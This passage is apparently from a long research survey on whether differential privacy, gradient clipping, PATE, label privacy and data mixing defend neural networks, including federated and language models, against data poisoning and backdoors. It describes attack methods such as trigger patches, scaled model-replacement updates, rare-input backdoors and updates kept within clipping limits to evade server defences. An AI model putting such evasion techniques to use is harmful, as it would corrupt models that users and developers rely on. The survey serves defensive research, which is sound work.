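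Loss curves published by Razmi and colleagues support the same conclusion. With no privacy noise, the loss on triggered pictures dropped below the loss on clean ones within the first few passes over the training data. At an epsilon of 1, the loss on triggered pictures was higher early in training. Razmi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who use DP-SGD stop training early.

Fading doesn't prove that the network learned a rule, because a network that has memorized the mislabelled spaniel also makes little error on it. The two kinds of learning differ in how much gradient each example contributes. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) measured this on CIFAR-10 with randomly mislabelled pictures, which share no pattern. When 1 percent of the labels were wrong, the 500 or so mislabelled pictures together contributed nearly as much gradient as all the clean ones,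 so each contributed nearly 100 times as much as a clean picture. The paper's explanation is that clean examples help the network learn one another, while each mislabelled one has to be learned by itself. Clipping should therefore hinder the learning of mislabelled examples most.

Hong and colleagues compared two retraining runs on Purchase-100, each with a single poison aimed at the same target. Under ordinary training the attack succeeded, and the poisoned gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one. Under DP-SGD, with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.1, the attack failed and the ratio was 1.14. The direction of the poisoned gradient relative to the clean ones also fluctuated less, with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.073. Because the comparison covers only one target, it does little more than illustrate the mechanism.

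The ratio followed a less clear pattern in the indiscriminate attacks. Clipping cut the accuracy lost to random label flipping by more than half, but it only lowered the average ratio from 2.53 to 2.22. In the attack built from thousands of copies of one coat image, the ratio rose from 2.50 to 3.65 and clipping didn't help. The ratio probably rose because the copies' identical gradients don't cancel when averaged the way varied clean gradients do.

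### Privacy without clipping

If the guarantee itself protects, a private method that doesn't clip should protect too. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested this with objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimizes. As epsilon grows, the random term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary training, whereas DP-SGD still clips when the noise is gone.

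They used a simple targeted attack on logistic regression. The attacker picks a test example, gives it the wrong label, and puts five copies of it into the training set in place of five other examples. To judge a defence they introduced two measures. The first, vulnerability difference, compares losses on the target, where a higher loss means a worse prediction:

$$V = \frac{L(\text{defended, poisoned}) - L(\text{ordinary, clean})}{L(\text{ordinary, poisoned}) - L(\text{ordinary, clean})}.$$

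Each $L$ is the target's loss for a model trained with or without the defence, on clean or poisoned data. A score of 0 means the defence restored the prediction of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 means it was no better than no defence. The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence raises the loss on other examples by more than a chosen amount.

Oprea and Jagielski ran the attack on the artificial dataset of Ma and colleagues, rescaled so that every point lies on a circle, and on handwritten threes and fives from MNIST.

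| Dataset | Epsilon | Accuracy | Median vulnerability difference | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Artificial | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Artificial | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 0.19 |

Every median score is above 1, and the scores get worse as privacy gets stronger. A quarter of the MNIST targets at an epsilon of 0.5 scored above 88. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that differential privacy is not a defence against poisoning by itself.

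However, their score doesn't isolate the poison's effect, because the baseline is a non-private model and any accuracy lost to privacy counts as vulnerability. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 0.02 on the target after clean training and 0.05 after poisoned training, and a private model has a loss of 0.30 either way. The poison has no effect on the private model, but its vulnerability difference is (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.05 − 0.02), or about 9.3. This inflation is largest where the attack on the ordinary model is weak, because the denominator is then tiny. This is probably why the MNIST scores are so high, since five copies among more than 11,000 pictures barely change an ordinary model.

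Oprea and Jagielski deliberately compare private training with ordinary training. They accept the finding of Ma and colleagues that poisoned and clean private models differ little, but reply that a developer deciding whether to use private training needs this comparison. If the model gets a point wrong, it doesn't matter to the user whether poisoning or privacy was the cause. That reasoning is right for a defender, but a test of memorization has to compare private models trained with and without the poison. On that comparison, their experiment gives no evidence against the exception account.

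They also found that private models most often misclassified the points that were easiest to poison. The correlation between the damage from poisoning and the accuracy of the private models was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on MNIST. Both weaknesses may arise because few other training examples support the right answer for these points. Private training then removes some of that support, which harms honest rare examples as well as attackers' targets.

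### Clipping without privacy

Oprea and Jagielski then trained the MNIST classifier with clipping but no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee at any clipping norm. The ordinary model's accuracy was 95.7 percent.

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Vulnerability difference: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Cases in which clipping beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09, 5.67, 21.06 | Under 25% |
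| 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01, 1.95, 5.00 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50, 0.24, 2.08 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57, 0.94, 3.50 | 50% |

A negative score means the clipped model, trained on poisoned data, did better on the target than an ordinary model trained on clean data. Friendly fire was zero for most examples, even with a much lower threshold for counting damage. Oprea and Jagielski infer from this that DP-SGD probably succeeded against poisons in earlier work because of clipping, and that private algorithms benefit from being robust for other reasons.

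The evidence for clipping here is weak. The experiment used 20 targets, according to an appendix, so 45, 60 and 50 percent are 9, 12 and 10 targets, about what chance would give. Clipping did clearly better than objective perturbation, whose scores were nearly always above 1, but half the time it was worse than doing nothing. Five copies may also have been a poor number to test, because in Hong and colleagues' tests clipping stopped most attacks that used one poison, but an attacker who could use about five got past it.

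Stronger evidence comes from a study that did not involve poisoning. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) planted artificial recordings, called canaries, in the training data of speech-recognition models with 300 million and 600 million parameters, then tested how well the models had memorized them. Clipping each example's gradient removed the memorization almost completely, even for canaries that appeared several times, although no noise was added and epsilon was therefore infinite. Clipping the average gradient of a group of examples gave weaker protection, which is relevant to the two studies of gradient matching that clipped only the batch average.

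*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect for a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. Randomly mislabelled examples had larger estimated gradients, so the algorithm clipped them far more often than correctly labelled ones. The clipped model had higher test accuracy than the unclipped one until about half of the labels were wrong. Its training loss was higher throughout, as expected if it left hard examples unfitted.

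But clipping doesn't always work against wrong labels. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 analysis of linear models, which found that clipping the gradient of the parameters does not effectively counter them. A mislabelled example that the model gets badly wrong still contributes a gradient of the maximum permitted length at every step. The 2020 analysis recommended clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities instead. This flattens the loss for examples whose labels the model considers very unlikely, so they have almost no effect on training. The weak results on MNIST, also with a linear model, fit this analysis. The speech models were far larger and their canaries were a minute part of the data, so each canary's clipped gradient may have been too small to matter.

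Noise seems to matter most when poisons reinforce each other. Hong and colleagues needed it to stop combined attacks on Purchase-100, but it removed most of the model's accuracy. When Razmi and colleagues raised the noise with the clipping norm fixed at 1.2, the backdoor's success rate and clean accuracy both fell. The accuracy lost for each drop in attack success depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

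The optimizer could even reverse the effect of clipping. With the noise multiplier fixed at 5.6, Razmi and colleagues varied the clipping norm under plain gradient descent at two learning rates, and the attack's success rate followed a different pattern at each. At the lower learning rate, a small clipping norm left the backdoor strong. They speculate that with small steps and heavy noise the network could hardly learn what ordinary pictures look like, but still learned the repetitive, striking trigger. If so, tighter clipping removed ordinary learning before it removed the backdoor. Neither the clipping norm nor the learning rate appears in the formula for epsilon, so runs with the same number of steps had the same guarantee, although the backdoor's success varied widely between them.

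### Limits that don't come from DP-SGD

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which doesn't clip gradients. It splits the private data into disjoint parts and trains a teacher model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a separate set of public pictures, and a student model trains on those pictures with the winning labels. Adding noise to the votes gives the privacy guarantee. Razmi and colleagues trained 200 teachers on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures each, 40,000 in total, and made the other 10,000 available for labeling.

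PATE with no noise gave the best result in the comparison, with 2,500 triggered pictures. The important setting was the threshold, the number of teachers that had to agree before the student could use a label. Each teacher saw only about ten triggered pictures if the split was even, so the teachers often disagreed about a triggered picture, and a threshold of 180 votes then discarded it. The threshold lowered accuracy very little. Enough noise on the votes also weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy sharply, and epsilon was still 4 even at a noise level of 175.

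Without noise, PATE's epsilon is infinite. But each training picture belongs to exactly one teacher, so one poison can change at most one vote in 200. Epsilon doesn't reflect this strict limit because, without noise, there is always some case where a single vote tips the count over the threshold. Against 500 triggered pictures, noiseless PATE kept the attack's success rate at or below 1 percent, but its accuracy was 85.0 percent, a few points lower than that of DP-SGD or the label-privacy method ALIBI at an epsilon of 2.

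Privacy for the labels alone can protect as well as DP-SGD, which surprised Razmi and colleagues because it leaves the trigger visible. LP-2ST, a label-privacy method, randomly swaps labels among plausible classes. For a patched picture, these are probably its true class and the attacker's, so some triggered pictures get their true labels back. Concentrating the choice on the top few classes lowered the attack's success rate and improved accuracy. The random swaps corrupt the evidence linking the trigger to the attacker's class, without any need to clip a picture's gradient.

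*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), which introduced ALIBI, shows how far epsilon and memorization can come apart. It compared ALIBI with a version of PATE, giving both the same task: to train on data in which 1,000 labels had been switched at random. An attacker then had to guess, from the finished model, which of two wrong labels each of these pictures had carried in training. The attacker's success rate gives a lower estimate of the true epsilon. On CIFAR-100, at about 70 percent accuracy, the results were:

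| Method | Accuracy | Proven epsilon (labels only) | Measured epsilon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE version | 69.9% | 715 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 2.8 to 3.5 |

PATE had a far weaker privacy guarantee than the other method, yet it memorized fewer labels. A better attack might find more memorization in the PATE model, and the paper warns against reading too much into such estimates. But the attack would have to find much more for the measured ranking to match the ranking by guarantee.

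Borgnia and colleagues moved the randomness into the pictures themselves. In their method, DP-InstaHide, a developer averages $k$ random training pictures along with their labels, adds random noise to the result, and trains on many such mixtures. Each picture makes up only a $k$-th part of a mixture, so less noise can hide it. They prove that a training set of $T$ mixtures satisfies differential privacy with

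$$\epsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, so mixing makes the bound at least $k$ times better than noise alone. Mixing is also cheap, because developers already use it to improve accuracy, whereas noise usually lowers it.

The resulting epsilon is still very large. For CIFAR-10, with four pictures per mixture and a noise scale of 16 out of 255, the exact form of the theorem gives about 210 for 50,000 mixtures. Even this figure assumes that the differences between two pictures, added up over all 3,072 colour values, never exceed 1, and real photographs differ by far more. Yet noise of that scale was part of the defence that stopped even a prepared gradient-matching attacker.

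Mixing also worked against backdoors, without any noise. Borgnia and colleagues put a small random patch on 500 pictures of one class and left the labels correct. This attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on 45.6 percent of patched pictures from another class. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and blends the labels to match, cut this to 7.0 percent and raised clean accuracy from 94.3 to 95.1 percent. When every picture of the class carried the patch, CutMix reduced the attack's success from 98.3 to 14.1 percent, while averaging whole pictures didn't help (99.8 percent). Borgnia and colleagues point out that CutMix often produces pieces of the target class with no patch in them, so the network can't rely on the patch alone. CutMix works by breaking up the rule that links the patch to the class, so a test of exception-learning that took its success as evidence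 of memorization would give the wrong answer.

### What epsilon leaves out

Epsilon measures how easily an observer could detect that one example was in the training set. An observer who sees every parameter of a model trained without noise can detect a change in the tenth decimal place, so epsilon is infinite however tightly the developer clips the gradients. But whether poisoned data makes the network misclassify an image depends on how much the parameters change.

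Other privacy research has found the same gap. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and let epsilon rise above 100 million. It then measured how many of the most vulnerable training examples an attacker could identify with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Among defences with similar accuracy, every one without a privacy proof let the attacker identify at least 5.5 times as many. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) explains theoretically why this can happen at an epsilon of 7 or more, where the standard guarantee is essentially vacuous. It defines a weaker kind of privacy that covers only practical attacks, and finds that a large epsilon often corresponds to a much smaller value under this definition. In *DIME* (2026), attacks on image generators trained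 with DP-SGD on 1,000 photographs did little better than chance at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10.

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) comes closest to a direct measurement. It trained 240 private models on CIFAR-100 at epsilons from 1 to 50 and estimated Feldman's memorization score for the 500 most memorized examples. The average score rose with epsilon but stayed well below the theoretical limit set by the privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 10 or more, that limit rules out almost nothing, so the low scores there came from some other part of the training.

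When a developer changes only the noise, a lower epsilon goes with less memorization, and Borgnia and colleagues found that their theorem predicted the success of different mixing and noise settings surprisingly well. Epsilon is a less reliable guide for comparing different training recipes. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD under dozens of combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps, setting the noise each time to give the same epsilon. They kept only the models that had learned the task well. At an epsilon of 8, some versions of Llama-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, could name the genre of more than 80 percent of a set of invented authors from the training data, while others could do so for hardly any. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all went with more memorization, and tuning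 for accuracy tended to favour these settings.

Part of this spread may come from groups, because the dataset contained several paraphrases of each fact and the guarantee covers one text at a time. But two models with the same epsilon had still learned very different amounts about the same authors. If a backdoor experiment reports only its epsilon, readers therefore can't tell how much the training suppressed the learning of exceptions. An experimenter could find out by adding a few hundred randomly mislabelled pictures with no common pattern to the same run and checking how many of their false labels the trained network reproduces. If it reproduces few of them and the trigger still works, the trigger did not depend on memorizing examples one by one.

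## What changes when the limit covers all of one participant's data?

Private training gives no useful guarantee against 500 poisons because it limits the influence of each example separately. A developer who can tell which examples came from the same person can instead limit the influence of that person's whole contribution. This is easy in federated learning, where many participants, often phones, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it on their own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one they received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round. Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri use private versions of federated learning.

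The server can clip and blur these updates just as DP-SGD clips and blurs gradients. If $m$ participants take part in a round and $\Delta_i$ is the update from participant $i$, the new model is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_i \text{Clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2 I)\right),$$

where $S$ is now the clipping norm for a whole update. The guarantee compares training with and without everything one participant contributed. An attacker with one phone and 100 triggered pictures is a group of 100 when the guarantee covers examples, but only one item when it covers participants. If protection depends on how many items the attacker controls, it should return when the limit moves to the participant and fade again as attackers multiply.

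A malicious participant can send any update, not just one computed from poisoned data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced an attack in which the participant trains a backdoored copy of the shared model and multiplies its difference from the shared model by roughly the number of participants in the round, so that the average lands on the backdoored copy. Late in training, when honest updates are small, one participant can replace the whole model this way in a single round. Clipping removes this multiplication, so some of its effect in federated learning is unrelated to whether the model learns the backdoor as an exception or a rule.

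### An attacker in every round

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 digits each. Thirty people took part in each training round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 chosen writers (about 300 pictures) as 1s. Federated learning researchers call this a backdoor, but it has no trigger, and honest participants could hold the same writers' 7s with correct labels.

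With an attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3 percent of participants being malicious, a clipping norm of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so clipping hardly affected them. A norm of 5 wasn't enough by itself, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise was too small for a useful guarantee. The attack also became harder as they raised the number of chosen writers from 10 to 50. This is consistent with each handwriting being its own exception, but they also point out that honest participants had more correct examples to undo the damage.

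In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) repeated the experiment with a real trigger and enough noise to guarantee a stated epsilon. Their EMNIST attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the picture 0. The experiment had 2,400 participants, 24 in each round, one of them malicious. In central privacy, the server clips whole updates and adds noise, as in the formula above. In local privacy, each participant runs DP-SGD on their own data, so the guarantee covers single examples.

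| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping norm 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping norm 5, weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Clipping norm 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Central privacy, epsilon 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, epsilon 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local privacy, epsilon 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, epsilon 3 | 10% | 62% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of privacy defend better than the methods of Sun and colleagues, but their main comparison uses a clipping norm of 5. At a norm of 3, clipping alone defended about as well as central privacy at an epsilon of 3 and reduced accuracy far less.

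The guarantee can't explain the fall from 88 to 6 percent either. A randomly drawn participant would take part in 1 percent of rounds, but this attacker took part in all of them and so contributed as much as about 100 randomly drawn attackers. An epsilon of 3 gives no useful bound for a group of that size.

Comparing central and local privacy is more informative. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, central privacy gave a lower attack success rate than local privacy on all four datasets and higher clean accuracy on three. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker labelled red cars as cats, central privacy at an epsilon of 2.8 gave 8 percent attack success and 78 percent accuracy, while local privacy at 2.5 gave 10 percent and 67 percent. These epsilons guarantee different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the results are consistent with local privacy having to obscure every example's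 contribution to weaken the attacker's many poisons, which harms ordinary learning more.

Local privacy also depends on the attacker applying it. When malicious participants skipped the clipping and noise but everyone else applied them, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Naseri and colleagues suggest that an attacker who trains without the constraint has a wider choice of solutions, and so more influence on the average.

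### More attackers

Naseri and colleagues then raised the share of malicious participants. The comparison is clearest on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 660,120 accounts, because both experiments had about 100 participants per round. The attacker added "I feel great" to tweets and labelled them negative.

| Defence | Success with one attacker per round | Success with many attackers |
|---|---|---|
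| Clipping norm 15 | 43% | 60% (20% malicious) |
| Clipping norm 15, weak noise | 35% | 57% (30% malicious) |
| Local privacy | 20% | 38% (20% malicious) |
| Central privacy, epsilon 2.2 | 15% | 35% (30% malicious) |

Every defence weakened as the number of attackers grew, which is expected when more of the protected items are poisoned. But the defences weakened only modestly for 20 or 30 times as many attackers, and the private models barely worked. With one attacker, the model trained with central privacy was 55 percent accurate on a task where guessing gives about 50 percent. A model that learned so little about tweets may not have learned much about the trigger either.

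The other datasets are harder to compare because the number of participants per round changed too. On EMNIST, with 100 participants who all took part in every round, central differential privacy at an epsilon of 3 cut the success rate of ten attackers from 67 to 20 percent. In the 2018 experiments, the backdoor stayed effective under participant-level clipping and noise once the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

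### Inputs that nobody else holds

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues with backdoors built from rare but natural inputs. One attack used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10, labelled "truck". Another used 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, labelled 1, and a third used positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled negative. Wang and colleagues report that such backdoors work when only 0.5 to 1 percent of participants are malicious.

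Clipping slowed these attacks but did not stop them, even when the attacker could change only the training data. An attacker who also controlled the training software did better by repeatedly pulling their model back within the permitted distance of the shared model, so the server had nothing to clip.

Part of the reason is that rare inputs need only a small update. Suppose the attacker changes the weights of one layer by a matrix $\Delta$. Let $x$ be a backdoor input as that layer receives it, and $x'$ an ordinary one. The change must shift the layer's output on $x$ by some amount $d$ and leave the output on $x'$ alone, so $\Delta x = d$ and $\Delta x' = 0$. Subtracting gives $\Delta(x - x') = d$, and therefore

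$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|d\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

If the required shift has length 1 and the nearest ordinary input is 0.1 away, the weights must move by at least 10. If it is 5 away, a move of 0.2 may be enough. This is a simplified form of a bound that Wang and colleagues prove. A 7 in a familiar handwriting style is close to thousands of other 7s, so the attacker needs a long update, which clipping shortens. An airline's livery that no other participant has photographed is farther from everything else, so a shorter update may be enough.

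The other reason is that no honest participant's data counteracts the backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare pictures, correctly labelled, to honest participants, and the backdoor weakened as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of them. When they hold none, the effect of each small malicious update lasts until the attacker's next turn. In the main tests the attacker took part once every ten rounds, so 500 rounds would allow 50 clipped updates in the same direction.

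This result is a problem for using clipping as a test of whether a model learns exceptions. Only the attacker holds the poisoned inputs, so these backdoors are a very clear exception at the level of participants, yet they survived clipping. But clipping only limits how much a participant can change the model in one round. Only enough noise, or a limit on how often each participant takes part, restricts their total influence. Adding noise did defend against the Southwest backdoor, but it reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrower ones, which fits the view that such attacks use spare capacity.

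Later attackers have exploited the same weakness. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on text models that changes only the embeddings of rare trigger words (the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model). Clipping loose enough to preserve accuracy left the backdoor nearly intact, and the backdoor still worked about 75 percent of the time under noise that noticeably harmed the main task. In *FTA* (2023), clipping undermined earlier attacks on three image datasets but had less effect on a new attack whose updates were much shorter.

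### What a guarantee for participants can prove

Participant-level privacy also yields certificates, which hold whatever the attackers send. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* works them out from the average confidence of many private models. Call the average confidence in the leading class $F_A$ and in the runner-up $F_B$. By group privacy, $k$ malicious participants can shrink $F_A$ by at most a factor $e^{k\epsilon}$ and raise $F_B$ by at most the same factor, ignoring delta. The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as

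$$k < \frac{1}{2\epsilon} \ln \frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

With confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.5, the limit is 2.9, so the prediction is safe from two malicious participants. A smaller epsilon raises the limit only while the models' confidence stays high, and the extra noise eventually lowers it. Each task therefore has a best epsilon.

On the simple task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s with 200 participants, the best epsilon was about 0.63. Clean accuracy was 97 percent, and the certificates covered about four malicious participants for the pictures the models classified most confidently. With the experiment's delta of 0.0029, even a prediction made with complete certainty could not have been certified against five.

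The certificate covers four participants, who together held 2 percent of the training data, roughly 250 pictures. It holds even if they alter all of that data and send any update they like. With an epsilon of 0.63 for each example instead, the same formula would cover only four pictures, which is nearly useless. Applying the limit to each participant therefore gives a guarantee against a few hundred coordinated poisons, provided that they sit in no more than four accounts. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who spreads a smaller number of poisons over five accounts.

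The proven limits may also be closer to what real attacks achieve here than they were for Ma and colleagues, whose attacks fell far short of what the theorem allowed. Xie and colleagues found that their lower bounds on the attacker's cost were generally close to the measured cost when there were few attackers or the attack was strong. A participant who can send any update of the maximum length comes much nearer to the worst case than someone who can only choose training pictures.

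### Recent attacks and language models

Some recent work describes a defense as "differential privacy" when it adds very little noise. *DOPA* (2025), which describes a backdoor planted by a single participant, tests it against a clipping norm of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Even if the server added that noise to the average of 100 updates, the noise multiplier would be only 0.15. An attack's success against this defense shows that it survives clipping, but is little evidence about how it would fare against participant-level privacy. Researchers continue to design attacks on private federated learning itself, as in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

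There is even less evidence for large language models. In *SafeLM*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model across 10 to 100 participants, up to a fifth of them malicious. A fixed-pattern trigger succeeded 91.3 percent of the time under plain averaging and 6.8 percent under their defence, while clean accuracy stayed at 98 percent. The defence reduces each participant's update to plus or minus one for every parameter and takes the median, which amounts to a majority vote. This limits each participant's influence without adding noise, and an honest majority can outvote changes that only the attackers support. Mohammad and Bayazıt give few details of the attack, so the figures need independent confirmation. They also trained a version with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 1 for their privacy tests, but did not include it in the backdoor comparison.

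## Does private training also erase honest exceptions?

Private training can test how a network stores a poison only if it suppresses exceptions that no attacker planted and leaves ordinary rules intact. Clean accuracy is a poor check on either requirement because it averages over thousands of mostly typical inputs. A better check is to plant harmless exceptions and see whether the model stores them.

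### Random numbers in ordinary text

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, such as "The random number is 281265017", to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. Nothing else in the text could help the model predict the digits. Carlini and colleagues call a planted string like this a canary. To find out whether the model had stored it, they ranked it among all the strings that could have stood in its place, starting with the one to which the model gave the highest probability. They then calculated its exposure:

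$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible strings. Nine digits allow a billion strings, so a canary in first place has an exposure of about 30. A string in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, which is typical for a number that was never in the training text.

| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
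| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | None | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The last figure is slightly above the maximum because Carlini and colleagues estimated exposure from a fitted curve. An exposure of 2.8 puts the canary in the top 14 percent of candidates, which would happen by luck about one time in seven. An epsilon of a billion gives no meaningful guarantee, so the guarantee can't explain why the canary disappeared. Clipping, perhaps helped by the tiny amount of noise, must have been enough.

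Private training suppressed the canary far more than a similar loss of quality did in other models. This comparison matters because a worse model might store less of everything, including canaries. Carlini and colleagues trained convolutional models of about the same size without privacy, with test losses between 1.24 and 1.29, close to that of the best private model. Their exposures were between 18 and 24. Standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), didn't reduce exposure. However, each private setting had a single canary and apparently a single model, so the small differences between the private rows mean little.

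Repeating a string makes an ordinary model memorize it more strongly. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy of a canary made it about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, and four copies were enough for complete memorization. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on over a billion sequences, 10,000 copies raised exposure, a measure of memorization, to only 10. Exposure is now commonly used to audit the privacy of models that are expensive to train (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*).

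Carlini and colleagues planted only one copy in their private runs. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested planted facts that were repeated during private training. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for 15 passes on facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" with fictional names. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, and the clipping norm was always 1. With no noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At epsilons of 13 and 6 it learned none, although the most frequent ones had appeared 900 times in total.

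The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. It shows that enough noise can suppress an arbitrary fact even when it is repeated many times. Clipping alone didn't suppress these facts, although it did suppress the canaries in the speech-recognition models, where they were a far smaller share of the data.

### What a model loses when it cannot memorize

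Many real examples are exceptions too. Feldman argues that a model has to memorize some of them to be accurate, because photographs and text contain a long tail of rare kinds that together make up a large part of the data. In his mixture of subpopulations, many appear only once in the training set. A model that gets such a one-off example wrong will probably get later members of its subpopulation wrong as well. A special case of his theorem puts a price on this:

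$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}.$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected share of all inputs that come from a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in training. If most one-off examples came from subpopulations that would never recur, $\tau_1$ would be close to zero and a model could ignore those examples. In a long-tailed dataset, enough of them come from subpopulations that will recur that ignoring them makes the model less accurate.

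Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. A model that can't memorize them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible error, which is about 15 percent when there are ten equally common classes.

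In the same case, differential privacy makes some of this loss unavoidable, and the amount depends on epsilon. A model that hasn't seen a one-off example guesses its label correctly 10 percent of the time. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, training on the example can raise this to at most 27 percent, so the model still loses at least about 6 of the 7 points. At an epsilon of 3, the limit is about 95 percent and the unavoidable loss falls to about 0.4 points. Any further loss at that setting would come from the training method, not the privacy guarantee.

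According to Feldman, a learner can't tell from a single example whether it is a useless outlier or the first sign of a subpopulation that will recur. An attacker can exploit this by putting false labels on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A network can recognize a spaniel labelled "truck" as an error because the training set has thousands of other dogs labelled "dog". It has no such evidence about an unfamiliar kind of picture, like the Southwest planes in the federated experiments of Wang and colleagues, so a false label looks like a correct one. Training that prevents the network from memorizing the poison will also prevent it from memorizing an honest picture that is equally unfamiliar.

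Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by removing the most memorized pictures from ImageNet, the 32 percent with memorization scores of at least 0.3. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percent, compared with about 2.6 percent when they removed the same number of pictures at random. The difference is modest, but the memorized pictures included mislabelled ones and outliers, which one would expect to contribute less to accuracy than typical pictures.

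They also looked for pairs in which a training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92 percent of the test set. Of these test pictures, 1,298 were paired with only one training picture. In most pairs, the two pictures looked obviously similar. As in the frog-and-aeroplane attack, one training picture largely determines the prediction on another picture, but here the training pictures are honest.

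When Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by retraining only the last layer of a network, they could no longer detect the memorized examples. They concluded that most memorization happens in the deeper layers. The CIFAR-10 backdoor tests of Razmi and colleagues trained only a new classifier on top of frozen layers, so this training may have memorized few exceptions even without differential privacy.

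Later theory offers tentative support for the same conclusion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learning on long-tailed data requires memorizing one-off examples. It adds that nobody knows how far such proofs apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a model can also use memorized rare examples to handle new combinations of rare features.

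### Small groups lose the most accuracy

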